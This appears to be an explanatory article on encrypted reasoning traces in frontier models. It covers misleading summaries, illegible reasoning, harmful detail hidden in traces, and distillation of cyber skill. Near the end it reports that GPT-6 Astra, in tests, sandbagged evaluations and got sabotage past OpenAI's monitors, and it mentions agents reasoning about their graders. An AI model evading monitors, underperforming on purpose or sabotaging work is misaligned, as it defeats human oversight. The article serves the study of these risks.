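Panfilov and colleagues write on Snyk's research site that decoding a block returned roughly five times as much reasoning as the summary contained. They give the figure alongside a test on 120 programming problems per model and do not break it down by company. The recovered text was usually about as long as the companies' token counts implied, so the decoder models had probably not padded it. A summary should be shorter than the full reasoning, so the ratio is not a fault in itself, but it matters which parts the summary leaves out.

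One example comes from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Contestants are given some sides and angles of a pentagon and must find the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to its five corners. The minimum is 38 + 19√3, and they add 38, 19 and 3 to get the final answer, 60. Claude Opus 4.8 began its reasoning by identifying this as a known AIME problem and writing "Answer 60", before it had calculated any lengths. It soon stopped calculating to try to recall the answer again, this time placing the problem in the 2019 contest.

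The summary of the same reasoning describes an orderly start, in which Opus applies the law of cosines, notices a pattern in the side lengths and prepares to set up coordinates. It omits that Opus had written down the answer first. Opus had probably seen the problem in training, which matters to anyone who uses such problems to measure reasoning, because a remembered answer earns the same mark as one the model worked out. The early answer doesn't prove that the later working was for show, since Opus may have gone on to solve the problem properly.

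Panfilov and colleagues report finding a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries while reading the traces, but they give no count and present only the pentagon case side by side. Opus also recognised the six-point problem from the Kimi K3 tests, calling it a known competition problem. These two examples don't show how often summaries mislead.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

When GPT-5 had to think about a chemistry topic and keep it secret, its reasoning began "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic and work through." Much of the rest is also missing articles and verbs. The researchers call it "illegible", which is a little strong, because a patient reader can follow a good deal of it.

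GPT-5.6 Luna, which decoded this trace, could have garbled it, but it probably didn't drop words, because its copy had the same number of tokens as the original. The request was also odd, and GPT-5 may write more clearly about ordinary tasks. Panfilov and colleagues had the impression from reading that writing like this was more common in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini, but they print only one example and give no counts.

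One possible cause of the barely readable reasoning is training that rewards only the final answer, and not whether anyone else can follow the reasoning. A summary turns this reasoning into fluent English, so the user can't tell that the original was barely readable. Unreadable reasoning is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because anyone who monitors a model's reasoning has to be able to understand it.

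### Harmful detail behind a harmless answer

In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 a question about car theft, adapted from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models' safeguards. The model's answer advised carmakers on preventing theft, but its reasoning also covered which cars were easy to steal and how thieves stole them.

The paper's abstract describes harmful information in the reasoning behind answers that safely reject a malicious request, but in this example Opus judged the question legitimate and answered it. The weaknesses it went through were already well known, so someone who stole the trace would have learned little. Panfilov and colleagues present the test, which is a single case, as a proof of concept. It does show that a filter that checks only the visible answer can miss what is in the trace, which would matter far more with a more dangerous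 subject.

### OpenAI's experiment with two students

日本時事新聞 reports the design and scores of an OpenAI experiment that tested whether exact reasoning traces pass on more skill than summaries. The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Afterward, both students received a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

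OpenAI gave both students two cybersecurity tests, before and after the reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in programs such as those in web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
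| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with the full traces did better in every row. Its teacher had done only defensive security work and programming, yet the student became better at attacking software. OpenAI therefore argues that even traces of authorised work can pass on skills that go beyond it. The tests suit this teacher, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that learned some of that skill from Astra might not have its safeguards.

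The scores in the table come from the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries instead did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. An attacker who can pay for long reasoning would still prefer the full traces.

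After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries also came fairly close to the other student, reaching 73% of its score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It is unclear how much the summaries contributed without a score for the same student model trained by reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI used one student model and plans to repeat the experiment with others.

### Can a rival manage with summaries?

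Two months before OpenAI's post, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the advantage of full traces can disappear. They worked with open models, whose full traces they could read, and trained some students on those traces and others on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, both kinds of student had improved by similar amounts. The group also tested summaries and answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and concluded that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. Alexander Panfilov is also the first author of the August paper.

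OpenAI used reinforcement learning too, and a gap remained. The two results may differ because OpenAI's student learned directly from the summaries, whereas Javaheri and colleagues first used them to reconstruct something like a full trace. A determined rival would probably reconstruct traces too, so OpenAI's comparison may understate what a rival could get from summaries. However, Javaheri and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on distilled students with at most 3 billion weights and tested them on mathematics, which is very different from having a large model attack real software.

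Together, the experiments suggest that hiding traces makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A company that wanted to go further would have to cut back the summaries as well, and perhaps the answers. Javaheri and colleagues point out that if a model left steps out of a mathematical proof, a rival would learn less from it, but so would a researcher who needed the proof.

### Letting a model consider harmful material

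Hiding the reasoning also lets a model think about something harmful without passing it on. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for protecting reasoning, since a trace can reveal information that the model withheld from its answer. Panfilov and colleagues accept this benefit. Developers could instead train models not to write such things in their reasoning, but that could teach the models to make their reasoning look harmless, which would make it less useful for monitoring.

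The car-theft example only partly supports this argument. It is a reason to withhold harmful passages, but the reasoning about a pentagon contained nothing harmful. Anthropic's API can already withhold part of Claude's reasoning on safety grounds. But a company that withheld only harmful passages would depend on a filter to find them all, and filters make mistakes. Hiding all the reasoning also withholds harmless passages, but it doesn't require a filter.

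### What users lose

A user who cannot read a trace cannot see which of their passwords it contains or whether someone else has planted an instruction in it. The scan of public logs found real cases of passwords in traces, while the evidence for planted instructions comes from two demonstrations.

Hiding the trace is only partly to blame for either danger. The danger arises because companies hide the trace and also leave a copy with the customer, who may pass it on. If a company kept the trace on its own server and checked who was asking for it, most of that danger would go away, even though users still couldn't read the trace. A company could also show the trace and attach an authentication tag, which can reveal changes without the text being secret. Users could then remove their secrets before publishing a log, though the edited reasoning would no longer pass the check.

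At a minimum, Panfilov and colleagues want companies to disclose when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning and to explain exactly how the encryption protects it. Neither step would help a rival copy the model.

The problem with summaries is harder for outsiders to solve. The August attack let researchers compare summaries with the originals, but it no longer works. Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policies have also explicitly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. A researcher trying to find out how often OpenAI's summaries are misleading would now have to break the company's rules. The companies have both texts, so they could measure how often the two disagree and publish the rate without releasing any traces.

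### Who gets to watch for misbehaviour

Andrew O'Shei, a developer who writes about AI, thinks hiding reasoning should not become the default. He argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing in a long task. He concedes that a model's written reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it often contains the first sign that something is going wrong. Without it, he argues, an agent that has stopped following orders may run longer before anyone notices, and may do something destructive in the meantime. O'Shei offers no cases or figures.

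Snyk's site has two fragments of the kind he has in mind, each a single selected example. In one, an agent reasons about the grader scoring it. In the other, a model reasons about its own alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intended. An agent that thinks about its grader may be planning to cheat, or it may just be working out what the task requires. A user who sees only the finished work has no reason to ask which it was doing.

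OpenAI monitors its models' hidden reasoning when its own staff use them, and with GPT-6 Astra it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools. This partly answers O'Shei's objection, because OpenAI may catch an agent that is deceiving its user. But OpenAI doesn't know each customer's business. A developer who could read the reasoning might notice that an agent had misunderstood which database it could delete, even if the plan looked fine to a general monitor.

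Panfilov and colleagues argue more broadly that, while the attack worked, outside researchers could check long-standing guesses about how the strongest models reason, instead of inferring it from summaries. They would like a wide range of people to take part in oversight, which the companies' own staff mostly handle now.

How much these people would learn depends on whether models reveal their intentions in their reasoning, and the trend is discouraging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra deliberately did badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The company notes that these results come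 largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally respects restrictions better than Sol did.

These findings weaken the case for publishing the traces, since outsiders would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's monitors. They also weaken OpenAI's assurance that it monitors the traces on everyone's behalf. Publishing them could make the problem worse if a company then trained its models to write reasoning that looked good to customers. OpenAI gave a similar reason for hiding the reasoning of its first reasoning model in 2024. But a company can publish reasoning without training on how it looks, so the risk comes from the incentive to do that training rather than from publication itself.

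### Middle positions

Panfilov and colleagues discuss deleting the reasoning after each turn, as a middle option between showing all of it and encrypting all of it. Deletion would protect people who share logs, but it wouldn't help oversight, because the user still wouldn't see the reasoning. It would also remove the record that an investigator would want if something went wrong.

*PART*, a method from *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), rewrites a trace so that people can still use it but a student model learns less from it. A small model removes the original model's self-talk and reorders the intermediate conclusions. In the paper's experiments, this consistently disrupted distillation across student models of different sizes and types. Users would get much more than a summary, but a rival could still use the conclusions. Javaheri and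 colleagues found that another defence, which slightly corrupts the teacher's output, lost nearly all its effect after the student went through reinforcement learning. *PART* would need to be shown to work after reinforcement learning too before a company could rely on it.

Outside researchers would benefit most from the proposal to stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Once rivals have caught up with a model, they can learn little from its traces, but researchers could still study how it reasoned and compare its summaries with the originals. This wouldn't help a customer whose current agent is misbehaving, and somebody would have to decide when a model was old enough. The company would also need to stop its older models from reading newer models' blocks first, or the older models' readable traces could reveal the newer reasoning. OpenAI has done this for GPT-6.2, according to 日本時事新聞.
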